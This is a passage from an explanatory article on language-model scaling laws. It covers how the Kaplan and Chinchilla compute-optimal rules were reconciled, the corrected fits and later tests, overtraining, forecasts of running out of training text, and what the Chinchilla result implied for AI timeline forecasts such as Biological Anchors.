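| Kaplan setup | 0.84 | 0.86 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 0.70 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match learning-rate decay to run length | 0.57 | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
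| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 0.52 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In the Kaplan models, this layer shared its parameters with the embedding table. Looking up a row of that table at the input takes almost no compute, but at the output the model multiplies its internal state by the whole table. Leaving out this multiplication understates a model's compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest.

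Warm-up is the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues fixed it at 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. The smallest models should have needed far fewer tokens than that for their entire training, but they had to process them all to complete warm-up. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warm-up tokens as it has parameters.

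The remaining cause was tuning. The Kaplan setup processed about half a million tokens between parameter updates, so a small model on its optimal budget received only a few hundred updates. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size and learning rate separately for each model size, along with a setting that controls how strongly the optimiser smooths noisy updates. The exponent then fell to about 0.50, and the predicted optimal model size at Chinchilla's compute was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size.

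This last experiment kept the learning rate constant after warm-up, so learning-rate decay cannot be essential to the Chinchilla rule. Laboratories use decay because it lowers the loss, a benefit that persists as compute grows, but decay has little effect on the best split between model size and data. DeepMind was partly right if "schedule" includes warm-up, as Porian and colleagues acknowledge, but the experiment DeepMind offered as evidence varied only the decay.

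The two 2024 studies agree about the counting error but disagree about how much of the gap it explains. Porian and colleagues have the better evidence, because they reproduced the original 0.88 and worked at roughly the original scale, where the counting error explains less than half of the fall to 0.50. They tuned their small models only at 20 tokens per parameter, which might favour that ratio, but they checked their tuning results for this and concluded that the effect was probably small.

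All of these faults shrink as models get bigger. The last layer becomes a negligible share of the compute, a fixed warm-up becomes a small part of the run, and tuning matters less. The Kaplan rule therefore described small models trained with settings meant for larger ones fairly accurately, and the error came from extending it to larger models. The faults were hard to detect from the loss curve. In experiments by Porian and colleagues, the effects of understated compute and poorly tuned training nearly cancelled out, so the curve of loss against compute looked almost the same before and after the corrections.

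Finding the mistake did not take much compute either. Porian and colleagues used 3.03 × 10²¹ FLOP for all their experiments, about 1% of GPT-3's training compute, although they had the advantage of knowing what answer to look for.

### Epoch AI's corrected constants

Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI, found out why DeepMind's parametric formula had recommended a smaller model than the other two methods. They did not have DeepMind's data, so they worked from a chart in the Chinchilla paper that shows each run as a dot, placed by its model size and compute and coloured by its loss. They converted the chart to a format that lists the position and colour of every dot, then translated these into numbers. The colour scale has only 256 shades, so they could recover each loss only to about 0.01.

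This gave them 245 of the more than 400 runs. They set aside five with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70% above those of other models with similar compute. When they fitted DeepMind's formula to the remaining 240, they got different constants:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The main reason was a fault in DeepMind's fitting program. The program searches for the constants that give the smallest total error across all runs. DeepMind averaged the errors instead of adding them, which made the result so small that the search stopped before reaching the best fit. One of the Chinchilla paper's lead authors confirmed this after Besiroglu and colleagues published their first version.

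The published formula rounds the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term of the loss about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens.

The precision DeepMind claimed had looked most suspicious. DeepMind gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parameter exponent, based on refitting the formula to random samples of the data. The searches in those refits had also stopped early, so they hardly moved from their starting points and all gave nearly the same answer. Besiroglu and colleagues found a range about 50 times wider. Precision improves only with the square root of the number of runs, so DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 runs to get such a narrow range, about 2,500 times the 240 that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered.

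The corrected parameter exponent is 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.02. For Gopher's budget, the new constants give an optimum of about 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. That is 18 tokens per parameter, whereas the old constants gave roughly 60. DeepMind's three methods now agree, and Chinchilla, at 70 billion parameters, was almost exactly the right size. The correction strengthens the case for the Chinchilla rule, but it also shows that the formula many researchers had borrowed from the paper had the wrong constants.

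However, the ratio is much less certain for larger budgets. At 10²⁶ FLOP, the corrected fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Tests of the rule up to 2026

Other laboratories have reached similar exponents with their own models. Besiroglu and colleagues cite Google's PaLM 2 report, which also found that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. They also cite work by the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, which found roughly the same but with fewer tokens per parameter for higher-quality text. Porian and colleagues mention a study of MiniCPM, a family of small models, that favoured more tokens per parameter than DeepMind did.

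In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues noticed that the model sizes reported in the Chinchilla paper do not match the dimensions listed beside them. A standard formula for counting parameters gives a different size for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. A modified formula reproduces 44 of the 50 reported sizes. When they refitted the loss formula with the reported sizes and with those from each counting formula, the optimum stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

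Schaeffer and colleagues then deliberately distorted the model sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor changes the optimal ratio but leaves it constant as compute grows. Adding the same number of parameters to every model does more harm because it changes small models by a much larger percentage than big ones. When they added or subtracted up to 40 million parameters, the fitted exponent α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48, and the optimal ratio began to rise or fall with compute. Leaving out an embedding table has much the same effect, which helps explain how that bookkeeping choice could have misled Kaplan and colleagues. But the study applied Epoch AI's fitting code to DeepMind's results, so it tests the analysis and adds no new training runs.

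Czech and colleagues estimated how much compute errors in the isoFLOP method would waste at a much larger scale. Meta had used the method to plan Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The researchers recovered the data points from Meta's published chart and compared the isoFLOP answer with a direct fit of the loss formula. The isoFLOP method recommended about 60% more tokens than the direct fit, and a correspondingly smaller model. Training with that split would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth $1.4 million by their estimate, with a 90% range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

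The waste is small for such a large error because the loss changes very little near the optimum. Most of the waste came from compute budgets where Meta's tested model sizes lay to one side of the optimum or showed too little curvature to locate it. Once Czech and colleagues removed those budgets, the two methods nearly agreed. The parabola's shape explains little of the waste, since simulated experiments with that bias and badly centred model sizes wasted only 0.2%.

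The most serious challenge is to the formula itself. DeepMind's version adds a term for parameters to a term for data, which implies that doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount whether the model is large or small. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this at Meta using 404 runs from an earlier study called Farseer, and found that extra data helps larger models more. They proposed

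L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

With k = 1 this is DeepMind's formula. On the Farseer runs and on 134 of their own, the best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45. For their own runs at about 10²² FLOP, which used larger models and more data than the runs used for fitting, the average prediction error fell from 5.2% with DeepMind's formula to 0.7% with the new one. On the equivalent Farseer runs it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. On DeepMind's original data k was closer to 1, and the new formula did about as well as the old one.

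The best split follows from the same algebra as before, with different constants. On the Farseer data, the optimal number of tokens per parameter falls by about 22% for each tenfold increase in compute, while the exponents fitted to Meta's own runs imply that it rises by about 19%. Videau and colleagues conclude that the direction depends on the data and the model design. The ratio of 20 is therefore specific to DeepMind's setup, though others have found it roughly right for theirs. A laboratory planning an expensive run has to measure its own. The equal-growth part of the Chinchilla rule has held up better. The two trends correspond to parameter exponents of about 0.56 and 0.46, which are close to the 0.5 of equal growth and far from the Kaplan exponent of 0.73.

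### Why laboratories train past the optimum

The owner of a model has to pay to run it as well as to train it. If users send and receive T tokens over the model's lifetime, at about 2N operations each, the total compute is

6ND + 2NT

A smaller model can reach the same loss if it trains on more text. Training then takes more compute, but processing each token afterwards takes less. Such a model is overtrained, meaning it has seen more tokens than is compute-optimal for its size. The term does not imply that the extra training harms the model.

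This table uses the corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues to quantify the trade-off. Every model in it has the same predicted loss as Chinchilla. The last column shows how many tokens a model must process for users before the compute it saves equals the extra compute used to train it.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute relative to Chinchilla | Compute per token in use, relative to Chinchilla | Tokens processed to break even |
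|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| 52.5 billion | 1.9 trillion | 37 | 1.04 | 0.75 | 0.75 trillion |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.30 | 0.50 | 2.5 trillion |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 5.2 | 0.25 | 24 trillion |

A model with three quarters of Chinchilla's parameters needs only 4% more training compute to reach the same loss, and one half the size needs 30% more. Below that, the extra compute rises quickly, because a small model's limited capacity accounts for more and more of the permitted loss. By this formula, no amount of text would bring a model with under about 11 billion parameters to Chinchilla's loss.

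*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) works out the best model size and training length when the budget covers running the model as well as training it. It concludes that anyone expecting around a billion requests should train a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla rule advises. This is consistent with the table, since a billion requests of 750 tokens each come to 0.75 trillion tokens, enough for the savings from running the 52.5-billion-parameter model to offset its extra training.

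Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models to see whether the benefit of extra text runs out. Quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but formulas fitted only at ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra tokens help at such high ratios. The last row of the table is therefore probably too optimistic. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) similarly found that scaling laws that account for running costs must be fitted on data that includes overtrained models.

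How far a laboratory trains a model past the compute-optimal point depends on the model's purpose. Porian and colleagues describe overtraining as increasingly common for medium-sized open models, citing Meta's first two Llama generations and Mistral 7B. According to Czech and colleagues, developers often still train the largest model in a family close to the compute-optimal point. Llama 3 405B fits this description. Dividing its training compute by six times its parameters gives 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter, nearly twice Chinchilla's ratio and more than twenty times GPT-3's.

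Overtraining also makes text scarcer. The 17.5-billion-parameter model in the table is a tenth of GPT-3's size, but it would need more than twelve times the number of tokens in DeepMind's whole MassiveText collection.

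## Whether there is enough text to follow the new rule

In July 2022, four months after DeepMind's paper, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in an essay called "chinchilla's wild implications" that text had replaced model size as the main limit on language models, and that nobody knew how much text was left. Other readers soon used this argument to make predictions with specific dates, and several of them can now be checked.

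### What the loss formula implies about data

The essay starts from DeepMind's published loss formula, with its rounded constants. The formula adds an irreducible loss of 1.69 to the avoidable loss, which has one term for too few parameters and one for too little data. The table applies the formula to several models, including two that nobody has built.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited parameters | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
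|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Infinitely large model | unlimited | 300 billion | 0 | 0.251 | 1.941 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 0.042 | 0.192 | 1.924 |
| Best split of PaLM's compute | 63 billion | 6.7 trillion | 0.087 | 0.105 | 1.882 |

Limited data adds almost five times as much to Gopher's loss as limited size does. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raises the loss by 0.031, but its extra text lowers it by 0.088, so its loss is 0.057 lower overall.

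According to this formula, adding parameters to Gopher could never close that gap. Even an infinitely large model trained on only 300 billion tokens would keep the 0.251 due to limited data, and its total loss of 1.941 would still be slightly worse than Chinchilla's.

PaLM used more than four times Chinchilla's compute, but by the formula its loss was only 0.013 lower. With the same compute, Google could have trained a 63-billion-parameter model on 6.7 trillion tokens, which by the formula would have lowered the loss by a further 0.042. Nostalgebraist concluded that there was no reason to build models of 500 billion parameters or more as long as more text could be found, and that if laboratories had to build them anyway, it would be a sign that they had run short of data. Nostalgebraist considered the shortage worst in specialised fields such as computer code, where the total amount of existing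 text was small compared with what models could use.

Some of this depends on DeepMind's faulty constants. With the corrected ones from Besiroglu and colleagues, an infinitely large model trained on 300 billion tokens would reach a loss of 1.949, compared with 1.974 for Chinchilla, so a big enough model trained on that much text could beat Chinchilla. It would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's compute, which is possible but a poor choice. The best use of PaLM's compute becomes a model with 154 billion parameters trained on 2.7 trillion tokens, close to DeepMind's estimate of 140 billion and 3 trillion. The essay was right that Gopher lacked data much more than size, but it exaggerated how much text the next models would need.

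Neither set of constants is reliable for an infinitely large model. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to DeepMind's lower-compute runs and used it to predict the higher-compute ones. The predictions got worse as the compute gap between the two groups widened.

### The estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens

Nostalgebraist then added up the text collections that laboratories had described in their papers and got about 3.2 trillion tokens, less than half of the 6.7 trillion that PaLM's compute seemed to require.

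The essay itself criticized the papers as too vague to show whether general text was running out. Different laboratories had also crawled many of the same web pages, so adding their collections together counts some text twice. A more serious weakness is that the total covers only what laboratories had collected by 2022. They had been training on about 300 billion tokens each and had little reason to gather more. DeepMind's MassiveText alone held 2.35 trillion tokens, and the estimate for the whole field was only about a third larger.

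If the estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens had been right, the limit would already have been close. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough text for a model of 160 billion parameters. Training it would take about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly five times Gopher's compute and only 20% more than PaLM's.

### Predictions of exhaustion

Cleo Nardo's *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (2022) estimates when models would reach the 3.2 trillion tokens. Nardo wrote the report that September, during a six-hour work trial for Epoch AI. A trend fitted to 45 language models published since 2018 shows the product of parameters and tokens growing about 6.8-fold a year. If laboratories divided that growth as DeepMind's formula recommends, tokens per model would grow 2.8-fold a year and reach 3.2 trillion in December 2023, rather than in May 2025 as on the older trend. Once they reached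 that limit, laboratories would have to put all further compute into parameters, so a rule that favours data would lead to very large models sooner.

Nardo was most confident about early exhaustion, one of eight implications in the report. Another implication was that organisations with private text would gain an advantage. Nardo expected Facebook, Google and Apple to benefit at the expense of OpenAI, DeepMind and the open-source group EleutherAI. Nardo also expected China to benefit at the expense of the European Union, because the Chinese government would be more willing to seize citizens' data. Only about a dozen organisations hold such private text, so Nardo thought they might find it easier to coordinate on AI governance.

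Two months later, researchers at Epoch AI published their own forecast in the first version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). They predicted that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026 and that lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

Nardo's date was clearly wrong. In April 2024, four months after the text should have run out, Meta released the first Llama 3 models, trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly five times the supposed total. DBRX, released the month before, was trained on 12 trillion. Training sets kept growing in 2025, when Alibaba reported about 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 and Meta reported more than 30 trillion for Llama 4, although Meta's figure included images and video.

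Nardo got the supply of text wrong but did not overestimate demand. The report's trend gives 4.4 trillion tokens for April 2024, well below what Meta used, partly because the trend describes a typical model and not the largest.

### How much public text exists

Villalobos and colleagues revised their study in 2024, this time estimating the stock of text from the web itself. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, which gives roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they reached a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a 95% range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages from which most open training sets come, holds about 130 trillion tokens, or 40 times nostalgebraist's total.

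Much of that text is junk. Villalobos and colleagues estimated from other groups' filtering experiments that laboratories can use 10% to 40% of it, after removing duplicates, without much harm to the model. But a model can train on the same text several times, and they counted this as multiplying the supply by three to five. The two adjustments roughly cancel, leaving an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens.

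For demand, they combined two projections. One continues the historical growth of training sets, about 2.4-fold a year from around 10 trillion tokens in 2024. The other starts from forecasts of training compute, C, and applies the Chinchilla ratio:

D = √(20C/6)

Demand for training text can be estimated from compute using C = 6ND with D = 20N, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. In the median projection, demand overtakes supply in 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032. A training run that used the whole stock of text would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than a thousand times the compute used for the largest Llama 3 model. If laboratories overtrain their leading models fivefold, demand overtakes supply about a year earlier.

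The forecast date for running out of text moved from before 2026 for high-quality text to a median of 2028 for all public text, largely because researchers had learned more about which text is useful. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on carefully filtered web pages did better than models trained on curated collections of sources such as books, Wikipedia and scientific papers. This made a large part of the web usable, although in 2022 most of it had seemed lower in quality than those sources.

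The data from 2025 fit the revised forecast fairly well. Qwen3's training set is 2.4 times the size of Llama 3's, released a year earlier, which matches the growth rate that Villalobos and colleagues had projected. At that rate, a training set would reach 400 trillion tokens in early 2028. But two models are weak evidence for a trend, and other models wrote part of the text in Qwen3's training set. Leading laboratories also often keep their figures secret, so Villalobos and colleagues had to guess the size of GPT-4's training set from its estimated compute and the Chinchilla ratio, which gave about 13 trillion tokens.

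The revised forecast is also sometimes overstated. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026) cites it as estimating that training sets would match the whole public stock of text in 2026, but 2026 is only the early end of the forecast's range.

### Private text

Nardo's prediction about private archives depended on public text running out, so it has not been fully tested. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook and messaging services such as WhatsApp each hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, because demand more than doubles every year and would soon exhaust even a supply several times larger. They also thought this text would be less useful than its size suggests, because social media posts are poorer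 text than most web pages, rival companies hold separate parts of the total, and training on private messages would gravely violate users' privacy and invite lawsuits.

The predicted winners and losers don't match what followed. By 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra were among the largest models, though OpenAI had no social network or messaging service to draw text from. A commenter on Nardo's report had quickly objected that DeepMind was unlikely to be at a disadvantage because Google's parent company owned it. Nardo replied that the two seemed to share little information, since Google had trained PaLM without using DeepMind's result. Nardo's reply no longer applies because the two research groups merged in 2023.

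### Training on the same text more than once

The calculations by nostalgebraist and Nardo, like DeepMind's formula, assume that a model is trained on each piece of text once. Chinchilla, however, was trained on MassiveWeb, DeepMind's own web collection, 1.24 times and on Wikipedia 3.4 times.

In 2022 researchers disagreed about whether repeating training data was harmful. *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022) mentions an earlier claim that repeating even small amounts of data could do disproportionate damage. It also cites a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM that improved slightly when Google continued training it on repeated text, though less than it would have with new text.

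Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) measured the effect more systematically in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They found that up to about four passes over the same text help nearly as much as the same amount of new text, after which the benefit fades. Adding computer code also helped make up for missing prose. Villalobos and colleagues estimate from this work that repetition can make a collection equivalent to one at most 3 to 15 times larger. Four passes over nostalgebraist's 3.2 trillion tokens would have given 12.8 trillion, close to what Meta used for Llama 3. Even if the low estimate of supply had been correct, the limit would have been much less strict than it seemed.

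How well repetition works depends on the type of text. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) held the total number of tokens from each source fixed and replaced more and more of the unique text with repeats. In mathematics, repeated text did almost as well as new text. For Wikipedia, two passes did little harm, but further repetition made the loss much worse. Code and medical text fell in between. The difference may arise because Wikipedia consists largely of separate facts, and repeating one article cannot supply the facts in another.

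Too much repetition makes a model worse, because it begins to memorise its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text. This is called overfitting. The formula that Muennighoff and colleagues used has no place for it, since it assumes that further passes never do harm. Baron and colleagues prefer a later version with an explicit penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

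Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes over them. The last term is a penalty that rises with each extra pass and with the size of the model, and falls as U grows. With one pass the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to DeepMind's.

The newest research is about how much a laboratory could gain with plenty of compute but little text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary training methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, because the larger model overfitted. This suggests that the infinitely large model in nostalgebraist's argument would do worse than the formula predicts, at least with ordinary training methods.

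Kim and colleagues got around the problem with two old techniques. The first, weight decay, pulls every parameter towards zero during training, which discourages memorisation. Their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and the loss then kept falling as the models grew. The second, called ensembling, averages the predictions of several separately trained models. They found that a few small models could do better than one large one. With unlimited compute, the two techniques together should match the loss of ordinary training on 5.17 times as much text. An ensemble takes more compute to run, but they trained a single small model to imitate eight others and kept 83% of the improvement.

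Baron and colleagues studied a similar problem with limited compute. On 100 million tokens, an earlier method for dividing compute between model size and repeated passes over the data reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its predicted loss rose with more compute. They adjusted weight decay and learning rate for each model size and number of passes, and spent some of the compute on ensembles. This lowered the loss to 3.27 at 10¹⁹ FLOP and to under 3.20 at 10²⁰.

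These results show that existing methods leave much of the information in text unused. But the results come from tiny collections. Baron and colleagues used 100 million tokens, which is 1/150,000 of Llama 3's training set. Kim and colleagues expect the gain to persist with more text, but no published test comes near the scale at which a shortage would matter. If a fivefold reduction in the text needed held at that scale, it would delay exhaustion by less than two years at the growth rate Villalobos and colleagues project.

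### Text written by models

Paying people to write more would be slow and expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Language models write much more cheaply. OpenAI's models were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 36.5 trillion a year.

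A model's output may contain nothing that the model hasn't already learned. In some experiments that Villalobos and colleagues review, models were trained repeatedly on the output of other models, and their own output lost the variety of human writing and became steadily less realistic. Mixing in human text reduces the damage.

Synthetic data works best where a program can check the answer. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, with the winner determined by the rules, and AlphaGeometry learned to solve geometry problems entirely from generated examples. The new information comes from the check, which separates correct answers from wrong ones. ESRogs, a commenter on Nardo's report, predicted in 2022 that developers would get around the data limit by generating text and evaluating it before adding it to the training set. Alibaba did something similar for Qwen3, using earlier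 models to write material on mathematics and programming and to extract text from scanned documents. For ordinary prose there is rarely a reliable test of quality, and Villalobos and colleagues left open whether synthetic data would help as much there.

Nardo also predicted faster progress on tasks such as elementary mathematics, where examples can be produced without limit, than on tasks such as school biology, where they cannot. This prediction has done better than the exhaustion date. It fits the success of synthetic data in subjects where answers can be checked, and the finding that repeated mathematical text loses little of its value.

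The prediction that data would slow progress in general is harder to judge. By 2026 no obvious halt had occurred, and not everyone in the industry had expected one. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the chance that a lack of data would make scaling stagnate at 10%, according to Villalobos and colleagues. Laboratories also found ways to improve models with little new human text. One example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, announced in 2024. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and let it reason at length before replying. Progress might have been faster still with unlimited text, but this is difficult to test while the leading laboratories keep their training data secret.

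### What a data limit would do to the pace of takeoff

A shortage of text would gradually slow the gains from compute. Suppose laboratories split their compute optimally between model size and training text until they have used all the useful text, and can then only make their models larger. The loss from limited parameters would keep falling, while the loss from limited data would stay the same. The table applies the corrected formula to this case, with years based on training compute growing fourfold a year, the rate Kim and colleagues cite.

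| Compute beyond the limit | Years to reach it | Avoidable loss remaining, unlimited text | Avoidable loss remaining, fixed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.7 | 66% | 72% |
| 100 times | 3.3 | 44% | 59% |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 29% | 53% |

A laboratory would hardly notice the difference for the first year or two. After five years, it would have removed less than half of the avoidable loss instead of about 70%, and more compute could never bring the remaining avoidable loss below 49%. Repeating text would reduce the effect, though overfitting would worsen it. New writing would hardly help, because Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows 3% a year, while a fourfold increase in compute requires twice as much text.

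If takeoff depended on ever larger training runs, a limit on the supply of text would make it slower and smoother. Progress would also depend more on new methods, which arrive less regularly than new hardware. Laboratories would meanwhile have more compute than they could use well, so a more data-efficient method could have a larger effect when someone found one.

A shortage of human text would not affect every skill equally. Programming and mathematics are among the subjects where models can generate and check their own training material, and AI research relies heavily on both. The shortage might therefore slow progress in medicine or law without stopping AI systems from getting better at building other AI systems. AI research could then accelerate well before the rest of the economy. That would be closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to Christiano's forecast, in which broad economic change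 comes first. But research also requires experiments, and Villalobos and colleagues think that AI systems will probably have to learn from the real world to go beyond what humans know. Many experiments take a fixed amount of time no matter how capable the system running them is, which would limit the speed of a takeoff that depended on their results.

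## What the result did to forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

In 2022 the best-known forecast of advanced AI used a scaling law to estimate the cost of training, so the Chinchilla result changed one of its inputs. Some readers concluded that advanced AI would arrive later than the forecast implied, and others that it would arrive sooner.

### The Biological Anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a draft of the Biological Anchors report in September 2020, with help from Christiano and others. *Biological Anchors*, a summary on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the report's subject as "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

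The relevant part of Cotra's report starts with an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. She assumed that a transformative model would need about as much computation to run, which determined its number of parameters. She then used a scaling law to estimate how much data a model of that size would need, and from that calculated the training compute. She projected hardware prices, spending and improvements in methods to estimate the year when someone could afford the training. Other versions based the training compute on other biological quantities, such as all the computation in the brains of our evolutionary ancestors. Her weighted average of these estimates put the median date for transformative AI in the early 2050s.

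Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, recalled assuming that data must grow as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, largely because of the results of Kaplan and colleagues. This assumption already required much more data than the Kaplan rule, under which data grows only as about N^0.37. Her figure is closer to another result in the 2020 paper, a formula for loss in which data must grow as N^0.74 to keep pace with model size. The Chinchilla rule raises the exponent to 1.

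### The exchange under the link post

On 31 March 2022, nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, shared DeepMind's abstract and suggested that it presumably had implications for Biological Anchors. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, replied with a calculation. Since training compute C is proportional to parameters N times tokens D, the two assumptions give

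D ∝ N^0.8, so C ∝ N^1.8

D ∝ N, so C ∝ N²

A model 100,000 times larger than current ones would need 10⁹ times the compute under the old assumption and 10¹⁰ times under the new one, ten times Cotra's estimate. Hilton thought this would push forecasts of transformative AI back by a few years, to the extent that one trusted this part of Cotra's report.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later founded the AI Futures Project, thought the result should shorten timelines overall, because laboratories now knew how to reach a given level of performance with less compute than earlier projections had suggested. He proposed that this should lower the estimate in Cotra's model of how many parameters transformative AI needs.

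Hilton's calculation keeps the model's size fixed, while Kokotajlo's argument keeps its performance fixed. Under the corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues, for example, a compute-optimal model could have matched GPT-3's loss with about 40% less compute. Training a model of GPT-3's size on the optimal amount of data would have taken about ten times more compute, but would have produced a much better model.

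Nostalgebraist agreed with Kokotajlo about the real date, unless data became hard to find, and with Hilton about the date that Biological Anchors gives. Cotra's calculation estimates when it will become affordable to train a model that takes a sufficiently large amount of compute to run. It doesn't account for a better method getting more performance from a smaller model. If the method also uses more data at each model size, the forecast date moves later, even though every model trained before then is better than it would have been.

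A commenter on Cotra's update made a similar point, arguing that discovering a better way to train models could only bring transformative AI closer, because laboratories could still use the old way. The discovery doesn't reduce what laboratories can do, but a forecaster may have been too optimistic about the old way. If a new scaling law shows that more compute will help less than expected, it can push a forecast back even while it makes today's models cheaper.

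Another commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* argued that the brain probably lacks the compute-optimal balance of size and experience that would justify keeping the size fixed. To double its lifetime data, an animal must live twice as long or take in information twice as fast, and both have large evolutionary disadvantages. Brains may therefore be too large for the amount they learn from, in which case a smaller artificial model with more data could match them. Others replied that a larger model learns faster from the same data, and that evolution may count as a very long period of training. These objections weaken the inference from brains to smaller models, but they give little reason to treat the brain's size as a requirement.

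Hilton and nostalgebraist both came to think the effect was smaller than it first seemed. Hilton pointed out that forecasts already include some progress in methods, so Chinchilla should shorten timelines only if it amounted to several more years of progress than expected, and he didn't think it came close. Nostalgebraist reread Cotra's report and found that it had allowed for a broad range of data exponents, with substantial weight on 1 and above. The tenfold increase therefore applies to her central assumption, and her full forecast should move less.

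### Parameter targets and data targets

Nardo showed that the Chinchilla result can make a forecast later or earlier, depending on which biological quantity the forecaster chooses. Under the Chinchilla rule, the number of parameters grows more slowly than on the earlier trend, and the number of training tokens grows faster. A forecaster waiting for a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses should therefore expect a longer wait, while one waiting for a model to process as much data as a human does, or as all our ancestors did, should expect a shorter wait.

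The table uses Nardo's trend lines to put dates on this. In it, 10¹⁴ parameters is roughly the number of synapses in the brain, and 146 trillion tokens is Nardo's estimate of the data in human evolution, based on 200,000 tokens a day for two million years. All the columns assume the same growth in compute. The last column uses 20 tokens per parameter because DeepMind's published formula, which Nardo used, had faulty constants.

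| Target | Earlier trend | Nardo's version of the new rule | 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ parameters | Early 2029 | Early 2032 | Early 2031 |
| 146 trillion tokens | Early 2030 | Late 2027 | Spring 2028 |

The same result delays the forecast date by two or three years with one target and brings it forward by about two with the other. Neither target is a strong marker of the arrival of transformative AI. Nardo's other data target, the words a person encounters in 50 years, comes to about 3.7 billion tokens at the same daily rate, and GPT-3 had already trained on about 80 times that amount. (The original footnote gives 5.48 million tokens, an error that a commenter noticed.) Nardo also had little confidence in this part of the report, ranking it seventh of eight implications.

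Nardo ranked one implication lower still. Humans learn language from far less text than models do, so if data is what limits models, there must be room for better methods. Nardo compared this to hearing that a friend has run half a marathon in a good time with her shoelaces untied, which should make you expect a faster finish. A commenter called Paradiddle objected that everyone knows how to tie shoelaces, whereas research can stall for years for lack of an idea. Another commenter, Matt Goldenberg, pointed out that finding one large improvement also leaves one fewer to find. The human example shows that greater data efficiency is possible, but not when anyone will achieve it.

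### The two laws at large scale

Nardo also compared the losses that the Kaplan and DeepMind formulas predict for many combinations of model size and amount of training data. For most combinations, including all very large ones, DeepMind's formula predicts a higher loss. This looks like a reason to expect slower progress. The table shows a similar comparison for optimally allocated compute, using the 2020 law for compute and the corrected version of DeepMind's formula.

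| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss by the Kaplan law | Loss by the corrected Chinchilla formula |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 2.31 |
| 5.76 × 10²³ (Gopher's budget) | 1.71 | 1.97 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.32 | 1.88 |
| 10²⁸ | 1.05 | 1.84 |

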